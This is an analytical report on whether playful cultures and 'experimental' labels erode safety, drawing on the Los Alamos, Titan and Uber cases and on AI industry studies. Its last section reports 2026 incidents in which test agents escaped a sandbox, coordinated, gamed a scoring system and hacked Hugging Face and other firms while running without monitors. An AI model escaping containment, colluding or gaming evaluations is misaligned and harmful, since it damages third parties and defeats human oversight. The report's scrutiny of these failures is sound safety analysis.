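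But Slotin knew the work could kill him. Otto Frisch, who had led the group before him, recalled in *Critical Assemblies* (2021) that Enrico Fermi had given Slotin perhaps "an even chance to survive", and that the warning shook Slotin. According to the archive account in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, the men drove to the infirmary in "escape cars", so someone had planned for an emergency. Slotin seems to have been more like Apter's hang-glider pilot, who knows the danger and trusts his own skill, than like a person who thinks a tiger is tame.

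There is even less evidence of play in Daghlian's case. Frisch said that Daghlian was working alone at night, which was against the rules, and didn't know how slippery the blocks were. Daghlian broke a safety norm, but he could have done so because he was keen to finish.

Hutchinson and colleagues warn against dismissing these accidents as sloppy work. The scientists were under immense time pressure because thousands of soldiers were dying every day in 1945, and nobody could yet calculate accurately when such complicated assemblies would become critical. This defence is convincing for an accident that June, when water leaked into a box of enriched uranium and set off a chain reaction. The scientists used the same metal again three days later. The defence is less convincing for the two deaths, since Daghlian's accident came about a week after Japan announced its surrender and Slotin's came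 in peacetime. Habits formed in the wartime rush may have continued after it ended, and critics have a similar fear about habits formed during a hack week.

After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos moved the experiments to a separate site and had staff run them by remote control. Staff could work by hand only if a chain reaction could not start without several unlikely, unrelated accidents happening at once. The new rules also required written procedures and two independent devices that could each stop the reaction.

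Unplanned chain reactions still happened. *Criticality Accidents*, a summary from the US Atomic Energy Commission, covers 25 of them in laboratories, factories and reactors. Twelve occurred behind heavy shielding or far from any staff, which made injuries very unlikely, whether or not the operators had become more careful or stopped joking about the work.

### Titan and the "mission specialists"

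OceanGate, an American company, sold places on dives to the wreck of the Titanic. Its submersible, Titan, had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. On 18 June 2023, the hull collapsed about 3,350 metres down and killed all five people aboard, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) explains how OceanGate used labels to avoid inspection. Coast Guard policy limits certified passenger submersibles to 150 feet, roughly the depth rescue scuba divers can reach. Oceanographic research vessels have no such limit and are exempt from most passenger rules. OceanGate therefore began calling the paying customers on its earlier submersibles "citizen scientists", and later "mission specialists", a term from spaceflight. Some customers who joined dives off New York for $45,000 each said they had paid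 for a ride, not for research.

For Titan, Rush didn't even apply for research status. He registered it in no country, sought no certification and took customers to the Titanic in international waters. The liability waivers called Titan "experimental", but the word has no official standing for commercial vessels in the United States. It did warn customers of the danger, but they usually signed the waivers after paying and travelling to the port, while Rush was presenting Titan as indestructible. These labels served to avoid rules and liability, and there is little reason to think they made anyone more playful.

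OceanGate repeatedly got rid of people who objected. In January 2018, the director of marine operations inspected the first hull and raised safety concerns. Rush told a meeting that the director's idea of the correct approach was the opposite of his own, and soon fired him. The director complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which failed to investigate in time. The Coast Guard regards this as a missed opportunity for the government to intervene.

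In April 2019, an experienced submersible owner joined a test dive, heard noises like gunshots and warned Rush that part of the hull might be breaking down. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic. A pilot then found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate blamed problems with its support ship for the cancelled trip, did not tell customers about the crack, and fired the director of engineering in July.

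OceanGate built a second hull, and in July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang near the end of a dive. When a contractor passed on their concerns, along with her own about the navigation system, one of the company's directors replied that she lacked "an explorer mindset" and added that "we're innovative and we're cowboys and a lot of people can't handle that". OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended. Sensor readings from that season showed that the hull was seriously damaged, but the company kept using it.

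The cowboy remark is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a company's self-image helped to silence a warning. The remark recast a technical concern as a fault in the contractor's character. But cowboys and explorers are expected to face real danger, whereas treating work as play suggests that nothing serious will follow.

Rush had something like a protective frame, because he trusted an acoustic monitoring system to warn him before the hull failed. In December 2018, he dived alone to 3,939 metres in the first hull, and the system recorded 153 noises per sensor. He came back safely, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. This looks like normalization of deviance. Rush was risking his own life, so he probably believed what he said about the hull.

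Poor engineering is the most direct rival explanation for the Titan submersible's implosion. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists OceanGate's inadequate engineering process among the safety issues. A company with a more serious culture could have built the same hull if it had used the same process.

OceanGate was also short of money. Rush lent the company $1.85 million in the year before the accident, and it asked employees to go without pay for a time. It had already spent customers' fees on running costs, so cancelling dives was expensive. Titan sat uncovered in a Newfoundland car park for most of the winter because OceanGate had not accepted an offer of a protective cover for $1,750.

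Rush also had almost complete control. He left the post of director of engineering vacant for the 2023 season, so nobody in that job could refuse to approve the dives. The Coast Guard concluded that he did this to ensure the season went ahead. If so, he avoided the check because he knew it could stop him, not because he forgot it in the excitement of exploring. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026) examines the influence of power within the company, along with groupthink, confirmation bias and scarce resources.

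Afterwards, the Coast Guard recommended revoking submersibles' research-vessel status and reinspecting them under passenger rules, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan, Calling Implosion "Preventable"* (2025). The chair of its inquiry, Jason Neubauer, also wanted "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*. A lawful way to test unusual designs would give honest innovators less reason to avoid inspectors. Rush, however, reportedly said he could buy a congressman when an employee warned him years earlier that his operations were illegal, so a lawful option might not have changed his mind.

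### A test car in Tempe

Uber's self-driving car division is the best comparison with today's AI companies because it was developing an AI system and testing it among people who hadn't agreed to take part. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

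With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, not just soften it, and relied on the human operator to take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.

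Supervisors had cameras inside the cars but rarely checked the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. In the eleven months to February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber fired nine and retrained nine. These cases should have suggested that other operators were doing the same, but there is no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and boredom explains her behaviour better than play does. Investigators weren't looking for jokes or games and could have missed them, but it's hard to see what play would add to the explanation.

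The car's experimental status matters more. The NTSB called the system "developmental" and reasoned that safety depended on backups, since everyone expected such a system to fail sometimes. Uber had removed two of them. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and in autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one. Uber said that a new tablet had simplified the work and that using one operator per car let it run more test cars. This suggests commercial pressure, though the NTSB didn't establish that a race with rivals caused the decision.

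Arizona also required little of companies testing self-driving cars. Someone had to be able to direct the car if necessary, but companies didn't have to apply for approval or explain how they would keep operators attentive.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It put a second person back in each car and turned Volvo's automatic braking back on. A camera system now sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

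Uber also created a safety department, separated its operational safety staff from the developers, and let any employee request a halt to testing. It began building a safety management system, a formal organisation-wide process for identifying risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Uber expected this to take four to five years, so the NTSB could judge only the plan when it reported in November 2019.

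Uber and OceanGate both used the title "mission specialist", so someone looking for dangerous cultures by their vocabulary would have flagged both. Uber gave the title to retrained operators, along with at least 30 hours of instruction, a written test and a driving test, while OceanGate gave it to passengers, which helped disguise customers as crew.

### What three failures can't show

| Case | Play frame? | Experimental label? | Commercial pressure? | Ignored warning? |
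|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945–46 | Joking nickname, but the danger was well known | Yes, and accurate | No, but wartime haste until August 1945 | Yes, before Slotin's death: Fermi's warning and Daghlian's accident |
| Titan, 2023 | Doubtful: talk of cowboys and explorers | Yes, in waivers; research labels on earlier submersibles | Severe | Yes, repeatedly |
| Uber, 2018 | No evidence | Yes, "developmental" | Some: Uber wanted more test cars on the road | Partly: 18 operators caught breaking the phone policy |

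Experimental labels and ignored warnings appear in every row, but this does not show that they cause accidents, because all three projects were chosen on the basis that somebody died. If four in five experimental teams joke about their work, and joking has no effect on safety, at least two of any three accidents would still typically involve a team that jokes. Ignored warnings raise the same problem, because busy organisations also ignore many warnings that turn out to be wrong.

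A fair test would compare similar projects, including those that ended well. A playful laboratory with a thoroughly documented clean record is hard to find, partly because people rarely study clean records. The nearest example is the work on a Los Alamos machine called Dragon. In early 1945, Frisch's group used it to drop a slug of uranium compound through a larger assembly, which produced a fast-growing chain reaction for an instant.

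The group built the machine in a few weeks, and Frisch remembered much of it as crude. But the operator could release the slug only after checking that a number of things were in order. Nobody was hurt, though the final burst was about 60,000 times larger than a typical one and made the uranium blocks blister and swell. The machine shows that a group can give its equipment a joking name and still require strict checks, but one machine that ran for a few short periods can't show that playful laboratories are safe.

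One man interviewed for the Titan inquiry also seems to have combined an "explorer mindset" with caution. He had dived nearly 11,000 metres into the Mariana Trench, but said that in future he wouldn't dive where a submersible could get tangled unless at least a small remotely operated vehicle was on hand to inspect the problem. OceanGate had no such vehicle on site.

Hindsight also makes these accidents harder to judge. If Slotin had lived to retire, people might now tell his swim in the reactor pool as a funny story about a resourceful colleague. Investigators who know that a hull collapsed will also find its earlier noises more alarming than they seemed at the time. The case against OceanGate is less open to this objection than most, because people put their fears in writing years before anyone died. But we can't tell how many similar warnings engineers have given about submersibles that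 never failed.

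## How do AI companies handle risk and ethics in everyday work?

People who work on risk and ethics in AI companies mostly blame launch dates, performance targets and their own lack of authority when nobody acts on their concerns. Play isn't among the main obstacles they describe. However, researchers have mostly asked about other things and have rarely watched teams at work, so this is only weak evidence that play does no harm. Experimental labels are easier to document because companies openly release unfinished products and argue that doing so makes AI safer.

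### Many interviews and almost no observation

Most of what researchers know about AI teams' habits comes from asking the people in them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, only three used contextual inquiry (watching people work and questioning them on the spot), and only two used controlled experiments. Almost nobody has measured how often AI teams skip reviews, or whether they skip more of them during a hack week.

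If a researcher interviewed the hack-week engineer, she would probably mention the deadline and the out-of-date test copy, but she might not think to say that the project's name was a pun, even if the pun had affected her.

The older studies describe fairly haphazard work. Practitioners often came across bias in their systems by chance, and some were told to avoid public calamities rather than look for harmful biases. Studies since about 2023 have found more specialist staff, routine fairness tests and better documentation. In one, 26 people first interviewed in 2020 said three years later that their field was taking AI ethics more seriously.

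Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. We can't use that count to estimate what share of teams cut corners, because it counts studies, and some of them rely on people whose job is to raise such concerns. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a newer comparison of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, suggests that the problem persists, since even well-developed frameworks are still vulnerable to pressure to deploy quickly.

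A few of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed attribute neglect of responsible AI to an innovation culture. Some technically trained practitioners in Asia were enthusiastic about technological progress and played down responsible AI, and they often said their organisations put innovation before ethics. But only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia, and a person can be enthusiastic about progress without treating their work as a game.

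### "We have to get to launch"

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe what happens in practice when ethics is a low priority. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study predates most companies' published safety frameworks, but its account of how concerns get lost is unusually specific.

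Launch deadlines were the first obstacle. One woman who had worked at a large company said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time because they had to launch. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined during the design phase. The Oxford hackathon teams likewise talked about ethics most while choosing what to build.

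The second obstacle was measurement. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who heard about fairness tests would ask what score they needed to pass, and often there was no good answer.

The third was constant reorganisation. James, who had three bosses in three months, thought managers believed they could run "constant A/B tests on your personnel", as they did on their products. An A/B test shows two versions of a product to different users and keeps the better one. Ethics staff had little formal power and depended on persuading people they knew. Each reorganisation broke up those relationships, so this experimental attitude did weaken scrutiny, though it didn't make anyone think the work was harmless.

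Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who didn't work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because his company was well managed and reviewed its launches. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. He seems to have perceived little risk, but his confidence came from procedures and metrics rather than from a play frame.

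One ethics worker avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Bandura's term "euphemistic labelling" describes using mild language to make harm seem acceptable, but she used it to get an ethics check done. Her approach is limited because some ethical problems don't make the product worse for the people who pay for it. Several interviewees mentioned a case in which the right answer was not to use AI at all.

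Hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could cause harm, faces similar pressures. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts one established method to AI. An analyst starts with the losses to prevent, such as a customer not getting a refund they are owed. She then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, lists the actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each might come about. For the billing agent, one unsafe action would be closing a complaint it had misread. The diagram would also show that only the engineer could stop the agent.

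Hazard analysis takes time that teams may not have. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people who built complex systems, advised on them or taught the subject. One had tried a new method at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Others said software changes so quickly that analysts have to start again once they finish.

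Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because, if they recorded one and it later hurt someone, the record could make them culpable. Another company instead paid a bonus to employees who reported a possible failure that later occurred. One team left its designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

Interviewees told Martelaro and colleagues about speed, cost, liability and weak incentives. The researchers discuss play only as a possible remedy, in the form of card games that help teams imagine what could go wrong. They interviewed eight of the 37 people they contacted, which is too few to show how common any of this was, and the study is several years old.

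### What a 10% score for risk culture means

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, since revised), gives the twelve published frameworks overall scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

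Risk culture was one of 65 criteria used to score twelve companies' frameworks. A framework scored 0% if it never mentioned the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary account. Eight companies scored 10% or lower. Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for describing how it builds awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, asks engineering teams about early warning signs and holds regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory training in information security, and xAI got 50% for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

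A score of 10% therefore means that a company wrote almost nothing about its risk culture. SaferAI did not observe how the company's engineers worked. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have stronger practices than it describes in public, perhaps because detailed promises create legal liability. A company may also break its public commitments. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its framework scored 5% for measures to reduce risk, the lowest of the twelve, despite its relatively good score for culture.

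An independent auditor could check whether companies do what their frameworks describe, but seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for internal audit. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks, from the Emirati company G42. Some of the frameworks have also changed. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed, and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

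The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which draws them largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries set limits on how much risk is acceptable. American aviation regulators, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set a limit of this kind. Without one, even an engineer who takes risk very seriously may have no way of knowing when a project has become too dangerous.

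The evaluation did not score jokes or hackathons, so it provides little evidence about play. It does show that a company can loosen a norm in serious language. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it might give outsiders unredacted copies of its publications.

### Rush, bad news and resident critics

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use past disasters, including the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl, to examine AI companies. They argue that organisations usually know about the hazard before a disaster and fail to act on it. Andrew Smart of Google Research also worked on the interview study by Ali and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement about incentives isn't fully independent.

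Their first lesson is that organisations perceive risk poorly. Their AI example is a program that American health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure how ill people were. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had explicitly worried about bias and still missed it. People can therefore misjudge a hazard they take seriously, so poor risk perception at an AI company doesn't show that play caused it.

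Another lesson is that constant rushing can compromise safety. The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after cutting safety-critical work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner. Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern in AI companies' talk of a race, their rapid product cycles and their habit of letting people depend on test versions as if they were finished infrastructure. If they are right, it is hard to tell whether the effects of a hack week last, because these companies have few calm months to compare it with.

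Kroll and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to keep resident critics, or "curmudgeons", who question safety claims and look for ways a system could fail. They warn that appointing one isn't enough. In experiments on team discussions, a devil's advocate has little effect when the others know that she doesn't mean it. Kroll and colleagues don't connect this finding to play frames, but it bears directly on them. Everyone understands that her objections don't carry their usual meaning, so people can safely ignore them. Even a sincere critic can fail if she lacks independence, access to information, protection from retaliation or some influence over the decision. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger in the cold were sincere, but they couldn't stop the launch.

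Technology companies already accept such discipline where failure costs them money. Many use site reliability engineering to keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds this "error budget", engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but then face consequences, including a formal review. Kroll and colleagues present this as proof that ordinary safety practices can apply to AI. It is also evidence against blaming everything on playful culture, since the industry that popularized hackathons can enforce strict rules when its leaders want them.

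The paper relies on selected disasters and has the same weakness as the accident cases, because it includes no rushed organisations that came through unharmed. Kroll and colleagues also reject focusing on hypothetical future systems, which they think distracts from how real ones cause harm. SaferAI's researchers take nearly the opposite view. They want companies to prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet, because some harms could be irreversible and leave no chance to learn from mistakes. Kroll and colleagues are persuasive that a team can't judge a model's safety without looking at the people and software around it. But a company that waits for a hazard to become real may find it too late to add a check, and some hazards are already real, such as the AI agents that got out of test environments in 2026.

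### Releasing a product to learn from it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and Anthropic used the same label for its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. With this label, a company tells users to expect faults and invites them to report what they find. The label alone doesn't show whether the company tested the product less. To find out, researchers would have to compare the tests a company runs before a preview with those it runs before an ordinary release.

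In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety in 75 public documents collected by July 2025. They found that all three companies present safety as a continuing process of testing, release and improvement that nobody can complete beforehand.

OpenAI makes the fullest case for gradual release. It says it tries to prevent foreseeable risks, but "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a new tool. It therefore releases systems with safeguards to a steadily larger group and makes changes as it learns. It also says that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people can discuss the technology better once they have used it.

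Much of this is reasonable, because a company that kept a model secret for years and then released it to everyone could cause far more harm at once. OpenAI also does not describe release as a substitute for testing, and says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. Still, learning from release is safe only if the early harms are small, the company notices them, and it can still withdraw or repair the product. Those conditions probably hold for a chatbot that gives bad recipes, but they are much less certain for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

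Anthropic compares safety evaluations to flight tests of new aircraft. The comparison supports testing, but it doesn't fit public previews well, because a test flight carries a trained crew and no passengers. People who try a preview are closer to passengers, and the preview may also affect people who never tried it.

De and colleagues think the companies' language leaves room for failure, because a company that calls AI unpredictable can treat any harm as something to learn from. They also found the companies much clearer about sharing responsibility with users and governments than about who would answer for actual harm. Hoijtink made a similar complaint about military experiments. Both interpretations are based on what organisations say in public. De and colleagues had no access to internal documents, so they can't tell whether engineers who read that safety is "iterative" do fewer checks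 before a release.

OpenAI called the ChatGPT launch a Rorschach test, an inkblot that people interpret differently. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily may see the launch as a useful early lesson, while someone who expects sudden jumps may see it as reckless. Calling the release a preview doesn't settle this disagreement about how AI will develop.

### Doom jokes and YOLO mode

AI researchers often ask one another for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Some answer with a careful forecast and others with a joke. The term is widely used, but claims about how it affects anyone's work are based on anecdotes.

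Jokes about p(doom) are an awkward example for critics of play, because someone who says her p(doom) is 20% is clearly aware of the danger. If such jokes weaken safety norms, they probably do so by making it seem normal to carry on despite the danger, as McGraw and Warren's account of humour would suggest. But they may also keep people talking about the danger in an office where a solemn warning would be unwelcome.

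Companies use humour in their safety documents too. De and colleagues quote Google's example of a robot barista that is told to deliver coffee as fast as possible and throws the cup. The example shows a real problem, where a system follows the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose, and its silliness makes the hazard easier to remember.

Kroll and colleagues give the less innocent example of Meta's chief operating officer, who once named her conference room "Only Good News". The name could have been a joke, an instruction or both. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later testified that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Her testimony is a serious personal account, but it doesn't show that anyone kept quiet because of the room's name.

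"YOLO", short for "you only live once", has two uses in AI development that differ greatly in risk. In a YOLO run, researchers train a model with many changes at once, on a hunch, without testing each change separately. If the run fails, they usually lose only computing time. In YOLO mode, which Google's Gemini command-line tool offers as an option, a coding agent acts without asking its user to approve each step. Here the joking name refers to removing a safety check, which matters most when the agent can reach live systems.

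A joking name for a mode that lets an AI agent act without approval might encourage people to switch it on, or it might warn them that they are being reckless. Anthropic's name for the equivalent option in Claude Code begins with "dangerously", but users still have a strong reason to choose it because approving every step is slow. A company could separate the effect of a joking name from the effect of convenience by giving the same option a joking name for some users and a sober one for others, then counting how many in each group turned it on while the agent had access to live systems.

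## Do the AI incidents of 2026 support the claim?

The incidents of 2026 give little support to the claim about play, but they support a related claim about experimental labels. In the best-documented case, OpenAI monitored a dangerous test less closely than most of its staff's use of coding agents, and staff let the test continue after an alert. None of the main accounts lists playfulness as a cause. xAI's chatbot Grok is the only product involved that has a playful image, and it is hard to tell whether its irreverence affected internal decisions or was limited to marketing.

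### Three signs before the break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for a week.

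Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's accompanying technical report describes the second, on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

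On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The leaders handling the problem still didn't understand that the agents had been working together, or why it mattered.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

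The early signs were of agents breaking rules inside OpenAI, and didn't amount to a warning that the agents would attack another company. But OpenAI accepts that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response". Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. It asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their 91-page analysis doesn't cover the sighting in May or the advice on 27 June, which matter most to this question.

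The on-call staff may have let the test run because a hacking test is supposed to produce attacks, so signs of an attack looked like the test working. Gregory Bateson described monkeys signaling to each other that their bites were only playful nips. The responders may have mistaken a real attack for a harmless one because it came from a test. If so, the "test" label lowered the perceived stakes, which is the first link in the claim.

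This is a guess, and a more mundane explanation is that an engineer on call may not know whether she has the authority to stop someone else's expensive experiment. OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was at least part of the problem.

### What the word "test" allowed

OpenAI had a good reason for relaxing some of its protections. Its public products include filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and a company has to switch those filters off to measure how dangerous the model itself could be. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the safeguards were "intentionally not enabled".

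Besides the filters, the tests lacked the monitors that OpenAI uses to check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors already covered many of OpenAI's most important training runs and a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A monitor that only raises an alarm needn't distort a measurement of hacking ability, so the purpose of the tests doesn't explain why the monitors were missing.

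OpenAI had a defensible reason to leave its normal ChatGPT software and instructions out of a test of maximum ability. The instructions tell a model to stay within bounds, which might also make it look less capable. But leaving both out made the absence of monitors much more dangerous. When OpenAI repeated the test with them in place, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

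The contrast between OpenAI's coding agents and its hacking tests is about as close as the incidents come to testing the fourth link, that the effect remains after allowing for speed, money and competition. Both belonged to the same company, with the same rivals and investors, but OpenAI monitored most use of the coding agents and didn't monitor the tests. A general desire for speed therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the status of the work seems to have mattered. The comparison isn't clean, though, because OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring coding work and might simply not have got round to the tests.

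In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. They too were running without the monitoring used on public versions. Gioino also quotes a researcher at the think tank GovAI who called running tests with safeguards off "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents but didn't name one. That two competitors made the same omission suggests an industry convention that a model needs full protection only once customers can use it. This convention made more sense when a model in a laboratory could do little except produce text.

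Some of the hacking test's vocabulary sounds playful, but there is no sign that it made anyone at OpenAI less careful. The test was called ExploitGym, and the answer an agent had to find was a "flag", a term from the capture-the-flag contests that hackers hold for fun. Security professionals use these words all the time. The agents did go to great lengths to fool the test's scoring system, but this is a case of Goodhart's law that concerns how OpenAI trained its models, not how a playful culture affects people.

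### Surprise, money and missing people

Technical surprise is a strong rival explanation for the first escape, because OpenAI had checked the test environment beforehand and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. It explains the later events poorly. By 7 July the company had seen forbidden internet access and a compromised internal service, but it still restarted the tests after fixing the faults it had found.

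Commercial pressure could explain the quick restart, but the evidence is indirect. The model that did most of the damage was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch depended directly on it. The tests also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and CTech reports that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market flotation that might value it at $1 trillion. Those plans gave OpenAI reasons to keep its research moving, but also reasons to avoid hacking other organisations.

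The effect of staffing changes is harder to judge because many of them came too late to have caused the incident. Gizmodo lists several departures by safety leaders and notes that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, three months before the first sign of trouble. The company broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, only after disclosing the attack. An internal group of safety leaders still reviews whether safeguards are adequate, so the work didn't necessarily end with the team. Losing experienced people could help explain why the sighting in May never reached the right leaders, but nobody has shown that someone who left would have passed it on.

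### "So busy sprinting"

David Robinson made the most direct criticism of OpenAI's culture. He resigned after three and a half years and published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had helped draft the company's framework for handling severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

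Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's complaint about haste and trial and error. Robinson argues that OpenAI's policy of gradual release, which it calls "iterative deployment", guarantees occasional failures, and that these get bigger as the systems become more capable. Robinson says AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

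Robinson also considered staying to fight for changes, but wrote that colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had a chance even to consider them. This fits the interviews with ethics staff at other technology companies, who said that launch dates took priority over their concerns.

Little of this describes play. Trial and error is an experimental attitude, so the essay gives some support to the part of the claim about labels. But iterative deployment is a policy about releasing products, and the Hugging Face attack came from a prototype that OpenAI wasn't releasing. To connect the two, Robinson needs to show that people who get used to repairing products after release also become relaxed about experiments before release. That is plausible and close to the third link in the claim, but one former employee's impression can't establish it.

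OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also promised better security in its test environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of bad behaviour. It had paused some training after the attack, but the damage had already happened by then, which is why Robinson objects to trial and error.

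### Three disputed dismissals

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the attack. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they disputed in a joint letter published on 8 October.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes how their individual accounts differ. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI had objected, verbally and without details, to how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked.

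Balesni worked on ensuring that people could still monitor AI systems. He believed OpenAI had fired all three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The letter says he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

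OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the decision to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It hasn't published the evidence. An employer may have good reasons to keep such details private, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fired the three for ordinary breaches of confidentiality or on a pretext. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three allege a pretext.

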